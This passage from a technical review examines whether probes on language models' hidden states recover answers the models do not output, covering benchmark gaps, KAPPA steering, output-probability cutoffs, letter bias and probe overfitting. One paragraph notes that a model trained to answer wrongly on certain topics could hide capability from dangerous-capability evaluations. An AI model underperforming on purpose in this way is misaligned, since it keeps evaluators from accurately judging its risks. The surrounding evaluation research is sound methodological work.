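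| BBQ-Age | Stereotypes about age | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| BBQ-Religion | Stereotypes about religion | 79.6% | +0.7 | 67.6% | +10.6 |
| BBH-Algorithmic | Logic puzzles | 51.0% | +4.4 | 45.1% | +5.5 |
| BBH-NLP | Language and common sense | 61.1% | +5.1 | 59.6% | +3.9 |
| GSM8k | School mathematics | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU Humanities | Exam questions | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
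| MMLU Social Sciences | Exam questions | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
| MMLU STEM | Science and engineering exams | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research | 72.3% | −0.3 | 75.7% | 0.0 |

The largest gaps are on TruthfulQA and BBQ-Age, where models may answer wrongly for reasons other than ignorance. About half the BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer them, so the right option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option 13% to 27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that models tend to give a definite answer even when they should abstain. If so, much of what the probe recovers on BBQ is a judgement that the text doesn't settle the question, rather than a stored fact. Regularities in the datasets could also explain some of the gaps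 on both benchmarks.

On MMLU STEM, ARC-Challenge and PubMedQA, the gap is almost zero. Since the gap is a net figure, it could still hide many questions that only the probe gets right. Agreement rates limit how large that hidden number can be. When the probe and the model choose different options, at most one of them is right, so

share that only the probe gets right ≤ (disagreement + gap) / 2

On ARC-Challenge, Qwen and its probe disagreed on 1.5% of questions, so the probe alone was right on less than 1%. On MMLU STEM, the probe alone was right on at most about 5% of questions for either model. For Llama on TruthfulQA, that share was at least 19.6% and perhaps as high as 29%. The accuracy gap between a model and its probe can understate this share. On GSM8k, Qwen's probe was only 2.5 points more accurate than Qwen, but the two disagreed on almost 40% of questions, so the probe alone could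 have been right on up to 21%.

The near-zero gaps conflict less with Gekhman and colleagues' results than the two studies' headline figures suggest. Both studies tested factual knowledge, but Gekhman and colleagues' models had to recall an obscure name unaided, while a model taking MMLU sees the right answer among the options. The 40% that Gekhman and colleagues report also refers to the ranking of many candidate answers. When they measured accuracy, the probe added 2.5 points, about what Park and colleagues found on MMLU Humanities.

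The results on science and medicine are the most relevant to estimates of dangerous capabilities, because many tests of hazardous knowledge also ask multiple-choice questions about specialist science. If the invented weapons test behaved like MMLU STEM, a probe would raise the score from 55% to about 55.2%, still below the developer's 70% threshold, so the decision would not change. This estimate assumes that the model is trying to answer correctly. If training had taught it to give wrong answers on certain topics, as with Mallen and colleagues' Bob prompts, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's could be much larger.

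### Steering the answer toward the probe

Park and colleagues next tried to close the gap by editing hidden states while the model was answering. They used both their knowledge probe, trained on correct answers, and their prediction probe, trained on the model's own choices. For Qwen, the scores that the two probes gave to the first option correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 on MMLU STEM and ARC-Challenge, but at only 0.61 to 0.68 on TruthfulQA and GSM8k.

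The two probes also relied on different directions in hidden-state space. In the later layers, these directions were almost at right angles, as random directions would be in a space with about 4,000 dimensions. For Llama, benchmarks with larger angles had more disagreement between probe and model, with a rank correlation of 0.976 across eight benchmarks. Qwen's correlation was weaker, at 0.619, and not statistically significant.

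Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the prediction probe the knowledge probe's scores. If P is the prediction probe's weight matrix, with one row per option, and s_P and s_K are the scores from the prediction and knowledge probes, the new hidden state is

h′ = h + Pᵀ(PPᵀ)⁻¹(s_K − s_P)

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, (2, 1, 5), and the prediction probe uses the first two as its scores for options A and B. It predicts that the model will choose A. If the knowledge probe scores A at 1 and B at 3, KAPPA replaces the first two numbers with those scores, which gives (1, 3, 5). The prediction probe now predicts B, and the third number stays the same because the probe doesn't use it. In the main experiments, Park and colleagues multiplied the target scores by 10 or 30 to strengthen the effect, so the edited state would be (10, 30, 5) or (30, 90,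 5). The model's remaining layers then run on the edited state and produce an answer.

Edits at six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, closing most of the gap to the probe's 76.3%, and on BBQ-Age from 59.9% to 76.8%. Qwen improved much less on TruthfulQA, from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its probe reached 80.1%. On the reasoning benchmarks, the two models' best gains were between about 2 and 5 points. A simpler method, which adds the average difference between right-answer and wrong-answer states to every hidden state, raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA to 62.3%.

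KAPPA helped little on tests without a gap. Llama's accuracy on MMLU STEM fell by about half a point with six layers edited, and its accuracy on MMLU Social Sciences fell from 74.0% to 70.5%. The edits also transferred poorly between benchmarks unless both required similar skills. For example, TruthfulQA probes helped on BBQ-Age, even though the two tests differ in their option symbols and number of options. If all tasks shared a general signal for "correct answer", the edits should have transferred more widely.

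These experiments show that the probe's signal can affect what a model prints after an edit. They don't show that the unedited model could use the signal, because KAPPA gets its directions from probes trained on correct answers. Park and colleagues also found that edits learned from multiple-choice questions raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2% when it answered in its own words.

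In the same experiment, Qwen got 47.8% of GSM8k questions right when choosing among options, and the probe in that setting reached 50.3%. When Qwen wrote its answers freely, without any edit, it got 91.6% right. Changing the answer format revealed far more of the model's mathematical ability than reading its hidden states did, which limits how much a probe score can tell us about what a model can do.

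### A newer task and larger models

In 2026, *Structured but Silent* extended the comparison from factual recall to classification. It asked four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to work out what a user's request would require. Each request had three yes-or-no labels, for whether it needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world. For example, "Can you set a new alarm for me at 17:15?" gets a yes only for the third label.

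Probes got all three labels right on 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 requests. The models' own answers, given the definitions and four worked examples, were right on 54% to 69%. The gap was 38 points for Mistral 7B and 26 points for Llama 3.1 8B. But a classifier that used only the words and word fragments in the requests scored 86.0%. That is 18 points above Llama's own answers, so training on 1,600 labelled requests could account for most of the gap, even if the model had no hidden knowledge.

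The remaining 8 points probably come from information in the hidden states. On 220 further requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes' accuracy fell to between 58% and 62%, while the text-only classifiers reached at most 39%. The authors caution that their comparison used one fixed prompt and doesn't show that the models could never state the right labels.

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Park and colleagues also tested larger models, and the gap on TruthfulQA shrank as model size increased within the Qwen3 family. The last column shows the gap divided by the share of questions the model got wrong.

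| Model | Output accuracy | Probe accuracy | Gap | Gap as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5% | 78.7% | 22.2 points | 51% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6% | 85.8% | 14.2 points | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.5% | 89.1% | 9.6 points | 47% |

The probe cut errors by about half at every model size. Because the larger models made fewer errors to begin with, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's shrank by more than half, in percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. A developer with a fixed accuracy threshold should care about that gap, but someone asking why a model makes the errors it does may care more about the share of errors the probe removes, which barely changed. These results cover one benchmark and one family of models, and 32 billion parameters is still small compared with frontier systems.

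On GSM8k, by contrast, the probe was less accurate than the model. Qwen3 14B chose the right option 63.5% of the time and its probe 56.6%, so an evaluator who relied on the probe would have underestimated the model by about 7 points. Editing one layer with KAPPA lowered the model's accuracy to 53.0%.

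## How much of the gap is already visible in the output probabilities?

A model's printed answer shows only which candidate it scored highest. The scores can contain more, since the right answer may come a close second or lose to a token that the model favours on every question. Villuri and colleagues compared the model's answers, the margins between its output scores, and the probe's results on the same logic questions to see where the right answers were lost. They think the output scores already contained most of what their probe found.

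### One badly placed cutoff

Each question listed some premises and a candidate conclusion. The 600 false conclusions were each a single edit away from a true one. The edit usually made an affirmative claim negative or the reverse, but in a few cases it swapped two nouns, so the false conclusion used exactly the same words as the true one.

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time because all its margins were above zero, even though the margins had an AUC of 0.887. Villuri and colleagues found that the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. In a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, only about two values in a million fall at least that far below the average, so a NO was unlikely.

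The repair changes the cutoff for answering YES without changing the model. Villuri and colleagues fitted this single number, leaving out one logical structure at a time for testing, as they did with the probe. The fitted cutoff was a margin of about 2.93 each time, so the corrected rule answers NO when the model gives YES less than about e^2.93, or 19, times the probability of NO. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so moving the cutoff closed 31 points of a gap of almost 40, and closing the remaining 9 required the hidden states.

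No cutoff could have done much better, because the margins of true and false conclusions overlap. Their averages were 1.72 standard deviations apart. For two normal distributions with equal spread and that separation, a cutoff halfway between the averages would be right about 80.5% of the time, close to the 81.0% observed. The margin is a linear readout of the last hidden state, and its direction is the output matrix's row for YES minus its row for NO. The two groups were farther apart along the best probe's direction, at 2.28 standard deviations.

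Fitting the cutoff takes some labelled questions, but Villuri and colleagues got the same 81.0% without labels by placing the cutoff at the median margin, which forces half the answers to be YES. This requires knowing that half the conclusions are true, which an evaluator may not know on another test. Estimating the model's lean toward YES from prompts with meaningless placeholder text requires neither labels nor this proportion, but it raised accuracy only to 55.9%. The right cutoff also depends on the prompt's wording. When the researchers applied a cutoff fitted on one wording to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two wordings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

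### What worked examples change

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the cutoff. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and the share of positive margins fell from 100% to 52.2%. Accuracy rose to 81.9%, but AUC rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.893 on the 1,120 questions in this comparison. The examples seem mainly to have reduced the model's bias toward YES, without making it much better at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones.

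Accuracy rose more when the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering. It reached 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%, so an evaluator could have matched the probe on this test without using the model's hidden states.

Villuri and colleagues tested how far the pattern extends by varying the wording, answer labels and option order for five models from three families. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Once the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was near chance, however well the margins ranked the conclusions. Part of this is true by definition, because the sign of the margin determines a forced choice between two tokens. The empirical finding is that rewording a prompt mostly shifted all the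 margins together and changed their order much less.

The version of Qwen3-0.6B without instruction training also answered YES almost every time, with margins averaging 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so the lean towards YES predates training that rewards agreeable answers. The 4B version without instruction training had well-centred margins and scored 91.4%.

### Larger models

Villuri and colleagues repeated the test on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the table, "forced choice" means the model could choose only between YES and NO.

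| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's reported lead in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

By 4B, the model's own readout direction separated true and false conclusions as well as the best probe direction did. Its cutoff was already in roughly the right place, so refitting it barely helped. The 8B model scored poorly on free answers because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Using its margins to choose between YES and NO recovered those questions, and fitting the cutoff did not improve on that forced choice.

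The probe's remaining lead at 4B and 8B is small but probably real, since the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, though only just. Its practical value is modest. Qwen3-4B got 82 questions wrong, and the probe was right on 52 of them (63.4%). Coin flips would have been right on about 41, since the questions are yes-or-no. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0% against the model's 93.2%, a net gain of about 22 questions. It must therefore have missed about 30 that the model got right.

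### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the margin and the probe together help explain why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What can recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A better cutoff, or a prompt that recentres the margins |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Access to hidden states |
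| Absent | Low | About as low | Neither |

In the miscalibrated regime, the model's output scores contain the answer, but the cutoff is wrong. In the concealed regime, a probe can read the answer from the hidden states, but the output scores don't reflect it. In the absent regime, a linear probe finds nothing beyond what the scores show. "Absent" describes only the hidden states of one run with one prompt, and the model may still work out the answer if it can reason at more length before replying.

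For Qwen3-0.6B on the logic questions, miscalibration explained most of the gap. A smaller part, reflected in the AUC difference of 0.076, was not visible in the output probabilities. Some of the probe's signal may have had little to do with logic. A probe still reached an AUC of 0.817 without the premises, compared with 0.962 with them, apparently because many false conclusions are implausible on their own. On false conclusions that use the true conclusion's words in different roles, removing the premises lowered the probe's AUC from 0.915 to 0.592, so the hidden states do carry information about whether a conclusion follows from the premises.

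Villuri and colleagues designed a second task to remove the plausibility clue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. Every false endpoint is the true endpoint of another path, so the statement alone doesn't indicate whether it is true. A probe given only the statement scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to every statement.

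On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, close to the absent regime. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. These short paths weaken the general claim that output scores contain most of what a probe can find, because the probe was 0.204 above chance and the margin only 0.087, so more than half of the probe's signal was missing from the margin. Changing the cutoff would have recovered little. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, the maze margins had an AUC of 0.799, and a new cutoff raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

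### Written answers and larger models

On a yes-or-no question, the margin between the two answer tokens is easy to compare with a probe. When a model writes its own conclusion, no single pair of tokens represents right and wrong. For this setting, Villuri and colleagues use a baseline of ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4B model, with two other language models judging correctness, these features predicted whether an answer was right with an AUC of 0.947 under a strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for probes on hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to see in the text without a probe.

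The marking method also mattered. Keyword matching marked 15.7% of answers correct, while the judges accepted only 5.5% under the strict standard. Keyword marks depend partly on surface features of the text, so a probe can appear to predict correctness by picking up those features. Villuri and colleagues argue that a probe's success in this setting can't establish hidden knowledge until someone has ruled out the visible text as its source. They leave open the possibility that hidden states contain useful information about written answers.

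All of this evidence comes from synthetic English-language tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters. It also conflicts somewhat with Gekhman and colleagues' results on factual recall, where probes ranked answers better than the model's own verdict probabilities did, a difference that moving a cutoff can't explain. The results may conflict because recalling an obscure name is different from checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt.

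*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tests larger models on a more practical task, judging whether computer programs are correct. The researchers tried to predict which verdicts from Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b were right, using the probability that the model gave its own verdict as the baseline. The best method for Qwen first finds the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, by copying that part from one run into another and checking that the verdict changes to match. It then trains a small classifier on that part alone. Its AUC for Qwen was 0.11 above the baseline on familiar data and 0.09 above it on a programming language missing from the training data, but no method stood out for gpt-oss.

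A lead of 0.11 is much larger than the 0.01 that Villuri and colleagues found at 8B, but the two figures measure different things. Campos and colleagues predicted when a verdict was right, and they didn't correct the baseline for the model's bias toward one answer. A model that favours YES will also be confident in its wrong YES answers, so a misplaced cutoff may account for some of the lead.

### Preferences for particular letters

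In multiple choice, models can prefer certain option letters, which is the counterpart of the constant YES. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found this preference in 20 models, all now old. The model llama-30B scored 53.1% on the MMLU exam questions. Moving every correct answer to A raised its score to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

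Such a preference could be for the letter A or for whichever option comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters while keeping the options in place, which changed the bias little, and removed the letters altogether, which usually reduced it a lot. They concluded that the letters are a major cause of the bias, while position preferences vary irregularly between models and tasks.

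Their correction, PriDe, estimates how much a model favours each letter regardless of content. It takes about 5% of the questions, rotates the options so that each one appears once under every letter, and averages the logarithm of each letter's probability. The averages, converted back to probabilities, are the model's prior. On the remaining questions,

corrected score of an option = probability of its letter / prior for that letter

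Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, and its priors are 0.35, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.18. It would print A. Dividing each probability by its prior gives scores of 1.14, 1.40, 0.68 and 0.56, so the corrected answer is B. With only two options, this division adds a constant to the difference in log probability, which is the same as moving the cutoff.

The gains in accuracy were much smaller than the 31 points on the logic test. PriDe raised accuracy on MMLU by an average of 1.2 points across the 20 models. Averaging each question's probabilities over all four rotations raised it by 4.9 points but took four times as much compute.

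Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, explain why the correction that takes less compute achieves so little. They tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and split letter bias into two parts. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes as the options rotate. The skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are distributed across the letters. A common measure of overall bias is exactly the product of the two, so a model with a flip rate of 60% and a skew of 0.05 gets the same score, 0.03, as one with a flip rate of 15% and a skew of 0.20.

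Dividing by a prior mainly spreads the answers more evenly over the letters, but the model still changes its answer on nearly as many questions when the options are reordered. Combining each ordering with its reverse removes about a third of those changes, partly because the model settles on the same wrong option both times, so a more stable answer is not always a better one. Most changes occur on questions where the two leading options have similar probabilities, so an evaluator can use the letter probabilities to identify answers to distrust.

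A preference for certain answer letters probably explains little of the 20-point gap on TruthfulQA, because Park and colleagues chose the prompt format that spread each model's answers most evenly across the letters.

### When the letter doesn't match the choice

A model can also choose the right option and then attach the wrong letter to it. The letter probabilities reflect both steps, so we can't tell from them which one failed. Wong and colleagues' probes found the winning option at the end of the option list, but found its letter only near the point where the model prints it. They also tested where the printed letter could be changed. They ran a model on two versions of a question and copied the part of the hidden state that their four-way probe reads from one run into the other. In both models they tested, copying it at the end of the list had almost no effect on the answer's score,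 while copying it at the opening bracket just before the letter had a large effect. A probe at the end of the list may therefore correctly read a choice that the letter probabilities don't correctly reflect.

Villuri and colleagues produced an extreme failure of this kind by changing the answer labels so that models had to answer B if a conclusion followed and A if it didn't. Under one ordering of the options, Qwen3-4B's margins had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that its margin for B over A was higher for the false conclusion in 97% of true-false pairs. Moving the cutoff can't correct a reversed ranking, and accuracy stayed at about 50% when the researchers tried it.

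The information was still in the output, though, since reversing the sign of the margins would turn an AUC of 0.03 into 0.97. An evaluator would need some labelled questions to discover the reversal, and would have to check for it again with every prompt format. Using YES and NO as labels is easier, since the same model's AUC with them was 0.979. The case also doesn't fit any of the three regimes, which cover only margins that are informative in the right direction or uninformative.

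### Right answers among the top candidates

On open questions, which have no fixed list of options, the right answer may still rank just below the one a model gives. Asked for the capital of Washington state, a model may say Seattle while also giving Olympia a high probability. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure for such cases, Hits@k, which is the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the k highest-scoring tokens. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, the paper reports that LLaMA3-8B scored 17.2% at k = 1 and 57.9% at k = 5. Its detailed results give lower figures for k = 5, from 48.3% for well-known subjects to 36.9% for obscure ones.

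Even the lower figures probably overstate the model's knowledge, because the matching rule accepts some wrong answers. A token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "Iceland" would count when the answer is "Ireland". Tao and colleagues don't estimate how often unrelated tokens would match by chance. The score also rises automatically with k. On a four-option test, a model that always put the four letters in its top four would score 100% at k = 4, even if it ranked them in random order.

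Tao and colleagues also ran an experiment that is more informative because it doesn't use the right answer to pick a candidate. The prompt allowed models to reply "unsure". They blocked that reply and other uninformative tokens, took the highest-scoring token left, and let the model continue from there. On well-known subjects, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% and LLaMA3-70B's from 11.2% to 23.0%. Mistral 7B gained only 0.2 points. The larger LLaMA model could evidently answer many more questions correctly than it did when "unsure" was allowed. LLaMA3-8B's 13.6% is still far below its Hits@5 score of 48.3%.

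### What evaluators can do without hidden states

On yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests, output probabilities can replace a probe when the model already ranks the right answer well but a bias toward one token keeps it from printing that answer. They also recover answers lost when the model ignores the required format. These corrections use the model's own scores and few or no labels, so they can add little knowledge from an answer key. They can't recover an answer that the hidden states contain but the scores don't rank highly, as on the short maze paths. For long written answers, token probabilities offer no simple equivalent of the YES-NO margin.

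*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that commercial services rarely reveal the probabilities of answer options. Outside evaluators can still reorder the options, or ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Zheng and colleagues did with 100 samples per question for GPT-3.5. Counting works poorly when the model leans strongly toward one answer. With margins like those of Qwen3-0.6B, a true conclusion might have a margin of 3.4 and a false one 2.5. If answers were sampled according to the probabilities of YES and NO, the model would answer NO about 3 times in 100 for the true conclusion and 8 times in 100 for the false one. Chance could easily hide that difference on a single question.

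In the invented weapons test, correcting for letter preference would probably not change the decision. Zheng and colleagues got an average gain of 4.9 points on MMLU from all four rotations. The same gain here would raise the output score from 55% to about 60%, still below the 70% threshold and about 15 points below the probe's 75%.

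## When is a high probe score the probe's own work?

Some of the probe's remaining 15-point lead in the invented weapons test may come from its own training, and that part shouldn't count as the model's capability. A linear probe like the ones Park and colleagues trained for TruthfulQA has about 16,000 weights and only 2,208 training examples, so it can usually fit its training set perfectly even when the labels are random.

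Testing a probe on new questions rules out simple memorisation, but the probe can still learn to solve the problems itself or pick up a quirk of the benchmark that the new questions share. A researcher who tries many probes may also report one that scored well by chance.

### Reading a sum or doing it

The prompt "327+471=" contains everything needed to work out 798. A probe that gives the right sum may have read a result the model computed, or it may have read the two numbers from the hidden state and added them itself.

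Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried to tell these apart using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They collected 800 three-digit additions, half of which the model got wrong, and trained probes on 70% of them to predict the hundreds digit of the correct sum from the hidden state at the equals sign. In the last layers, several kinds of probe were right more than 90% of the time. Even if all their mistakes fell on sums that the model got wrong, they would still have been right on about 80% of those.

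If the sum probes were doing the addition themselves, they should have succeeded at any layer where the two numbers could be decoded. At layer 5 of 26, separate probes decoded the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the sum probes did poorly and reached high accuracy only in much deeper layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the sum probes were not simply doing the arithmetic. They think it more plausible that these probes refined partial, noisy information about the result than that they read a clean answer.

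The probe may therefore have done some of the addition itself. The hundreds digit of a sum depends on the two hundreds digits and on whether the last two digits carry, which happens in roughly half of random additions. A layer might encode the hundreds digits in a form the probe can easily use, while the probe works out the carry. The failure at layer 5 may also have happened because 560 training sums are too few to learn addition from digits.

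A linear probe has less scope for doing arithmetic. Suppose a hidden state stored only whether each number is odd, as x and y, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. A linear probe would compute ux + vy + b and answer "the sum is odd" when the result is positive. To be right every time, its weights would have to satisfy

b < 0, u + b > 0, v + b > 0, u + v + b < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives u + v + 2b > 0, so u + v + b is greater than −b, which is positive. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights work. A linear probe that reads whether the sum is odd therefore needs a hidden state in which the network has already combined the two numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) found a matching pattern in models trained on arithmetic. After the models' ordinary training, linear probes fitted on 9,000 sums could read remainders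 of the two numbers, such as their last digits. Remainders of the sum became much easier to read after the models received extra training on numerical structure.

But a network can combine its inputs without having learned anything. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) trained the same classifiers on a model's hidden states, on the raw digits of the input, and on the states of a network with random weights. All three gave perfect accuracy on remainders after division by 8, because the model worked in base 8, where the last digit alone determines that remainder. The trained network did better than the random one only on some targets that combine digits from several positions. Decodability is also very common, at 89% of 1,620 candidate cases in arithmetic in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026). Probes for different quantities used parts of the hidden state that overlapped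 more than chance would predict, partly because related quantities depend on the same digits. A high score for one quantity therefore doesn't show that the model represents it separately.

Recalling a fact is different, because the text of a question about someone's spouse doesn't contain the name. A probe trained on other couples can't work out who married this person, apart from clues such as a shared surname, so the knowledge has to come mostly from the model. Consistent with this, Gekhman and colleagues found that halving their probe's training set from 2,000 questions to 1,000 made very little difference. There is therefore more reason to suspect that a probe did the work itself on problems that someone could solve from the prompt, such as sums and logic puzzles, than on obscure facts.

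### Learning what the test rewards

A benchmark's right answers may share features that have nothing to do with the question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, January 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. Park and colleagues' probes scored 76.3% and 80.1% on the benchmark. Park and colleagues sampled four options per question, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a score in this range doesn't require knowledge of the facts.

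*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* explains one of the cues. Many wrong options are paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out is often right. This cue was hard to use in TruthfulQA's original method, which had the model rate each answer separately. Models could use it once evaluators started showing all the options together, as Park and colleagues did. Other cues are within a single answer. *judging by the cover* describes a classifier for a two-option version of TruthfulQA. The classifier uses six features of an answer's text, including length, negations and hedging. Without the question, it picks out true answers 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

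By the end of the prompt, the hidden state probably carries many of these features, and a probe trained on the correct answers would learn to use them. The model received no such training. This could explain much of the 20-point gap on TruthfulQA, but it is a hypothesis, since Park and colleagues' main results don't include a classifier that sees only the options. Researchers could test it by removing the questions from the prompts and retraining the same probe. If it still scored around 75%, the original score would be poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

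On BBQ, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions. Llama chose it on at most 27% of questions, so it wrongly rejected it on at least 23%. These misses make up more than half of its errors on both BBQ tests. A probe could reduce them just by favouring that option. But always choosing it would score only about 50%, and the BBQ-Age probe scored 89.1%, so the probe must also have distinguished settled questions from unsettled ones. That may be easier than it sounds, because the settled questions are unsettled ones with information added, which makes prompt length a clue. A fair comparison would add a fitted constant to the model's own score for "undetermined" and measure how much of the gap between model and probe remained.

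Results from other work are consistent with the hypothesis but don't settle it. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) scores each candidate answer by its position along one direction in hidden-state space. Choosing answers by this score gained 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, and at most 32 on factual benchmarks, over choosing the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. The method processes each candidate separately, so it probably can't detect which answer differs from the others, but its scores could still depend on hedging or negation. The gain may also be larger on TruthfulQA because its wrong answers are common misconceptions, to which a model trained on human text gives high probability.

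Moving a probe to another benchmark is a stronger test, because a quirk of one dataset shouldn't help on another. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warned that researchers had mostly tested truthfulness probes on their training datasets or similar ones, where a probe may rely on spurious features. Probes that Park and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA increased agreement on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points, compared with about 22 points for probes trained on BBQ-Age itself. Even the smaller effect is hard to interpret, because both benchmarks often reward the more cautious answer.

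In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on plain factual statements also worked on multiple-choice questions and summaries. A quirk of one set of multiple-choice options can't explain that. But when a probe trained this way judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions, about 36% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### Luck and the choice of layer

If a probe's true accuracy is 75%, its score on a 200-question test has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily score 72% or 78%. Suppose a researcher trains one probe on each of 32 layers, all with a true accuracy of 75%, and reports the best test score. If the layers' errors were independent, that score would be about 81% on average. The extra 6 points would come entirely from choosing the layer after seeing the test scores.

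Picking the layer with the best score inflates a probe's result, but by less than it would if the layers were independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar information. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured this inflation while probing 16 open models for the spelling of words. They trained probes at 12 layers and compared the best layer's score with the score of a layer chosen on other data. The difference was between 0.1 and 1.9 points, depending on the task. Picking the best layer this way can't produce a 20-point gap, but it could produce many of the gaps of a point or two.

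The number of test items can also overstate the evidence. Park and colleagues' TruthfulQA test has 2,208 items because they presented each question with its options in several orders. The whole benchmark has only 817 questions, and reorderings of the same question aren't independent evidence. If the items came from 300 separate questions, for example, the standard error on the probe's 76.3% would be about 2.5 points, instead of the 0.9 that 2,208 independent questions would give, though the gap is much larger than either.

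Chance also can't explain the probe's success on the model's errors in the invented test. Random picks would get about 22 of the 90 right, and even a guesser who knew that the model's choice was wrong would get only about 30, more than four standard deviations below the probe's 50. But this only shows that the probe found some signal that predicts the answers. A text classifier with no access to the model could produce the same table if it had learned from a similar answer key.

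### Random labels as a control

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn unaided. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, describe the method and criticise it. Researchers at the time were probing for grammar, for example by predicting whether each word in a sentence was a noun or a verb. A control task keeps the same hidden states but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Then

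selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a large probe scores 97% on the real tags and 90% on the random ones, while a linear probe scores 95% and 70%. The large probe has a selectivity of 7 points and the linear one 25. Hewitt and Liang would consider the linear probe's result better evidence about the model, because the large probe does almost as well on the random tags as on the real ones.

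High scores on the control task come from memorization. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the best strategy is to look up each word's tag in the training data and guess the most common tag for any new word. If 5% of the words in the test are new and the most common tag is wrong for 80% of words, this strategy scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.80, or 96%.

The method needs changes to work for question answering. If researchers gave each of the 200 invented questions a random "correct" option, no probe could be expected to beat 25% on questions missing from its training set, because nothing it had learned would predict their labels. Selectivity would be 75 − 25 = 50 points whether the probe had read the model's answers or exploited a quirk of the test. The random labels have to depend on something that recurs across questions, as words recur across sentences. Researchers could, for instance, assign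 a random option to each topic, so that every chemistry question has "C" as its answer. If the probe then scored 45% on new questions, its selectivity would be 75 − 45 = 30 points. The 45% would measure how easily this kind of probe learns a rule unrelated to the right answers, but not how much the probe relied on such rules in the real task.

Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes by selectivity at all. Selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and it can favour a less accurate probe over a more accurate one. They would always use the most accurate probe available.

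### What "containing the answer" means

Their reason comes from information theory. Let T be the label and R the hidden state. The information that R carries about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

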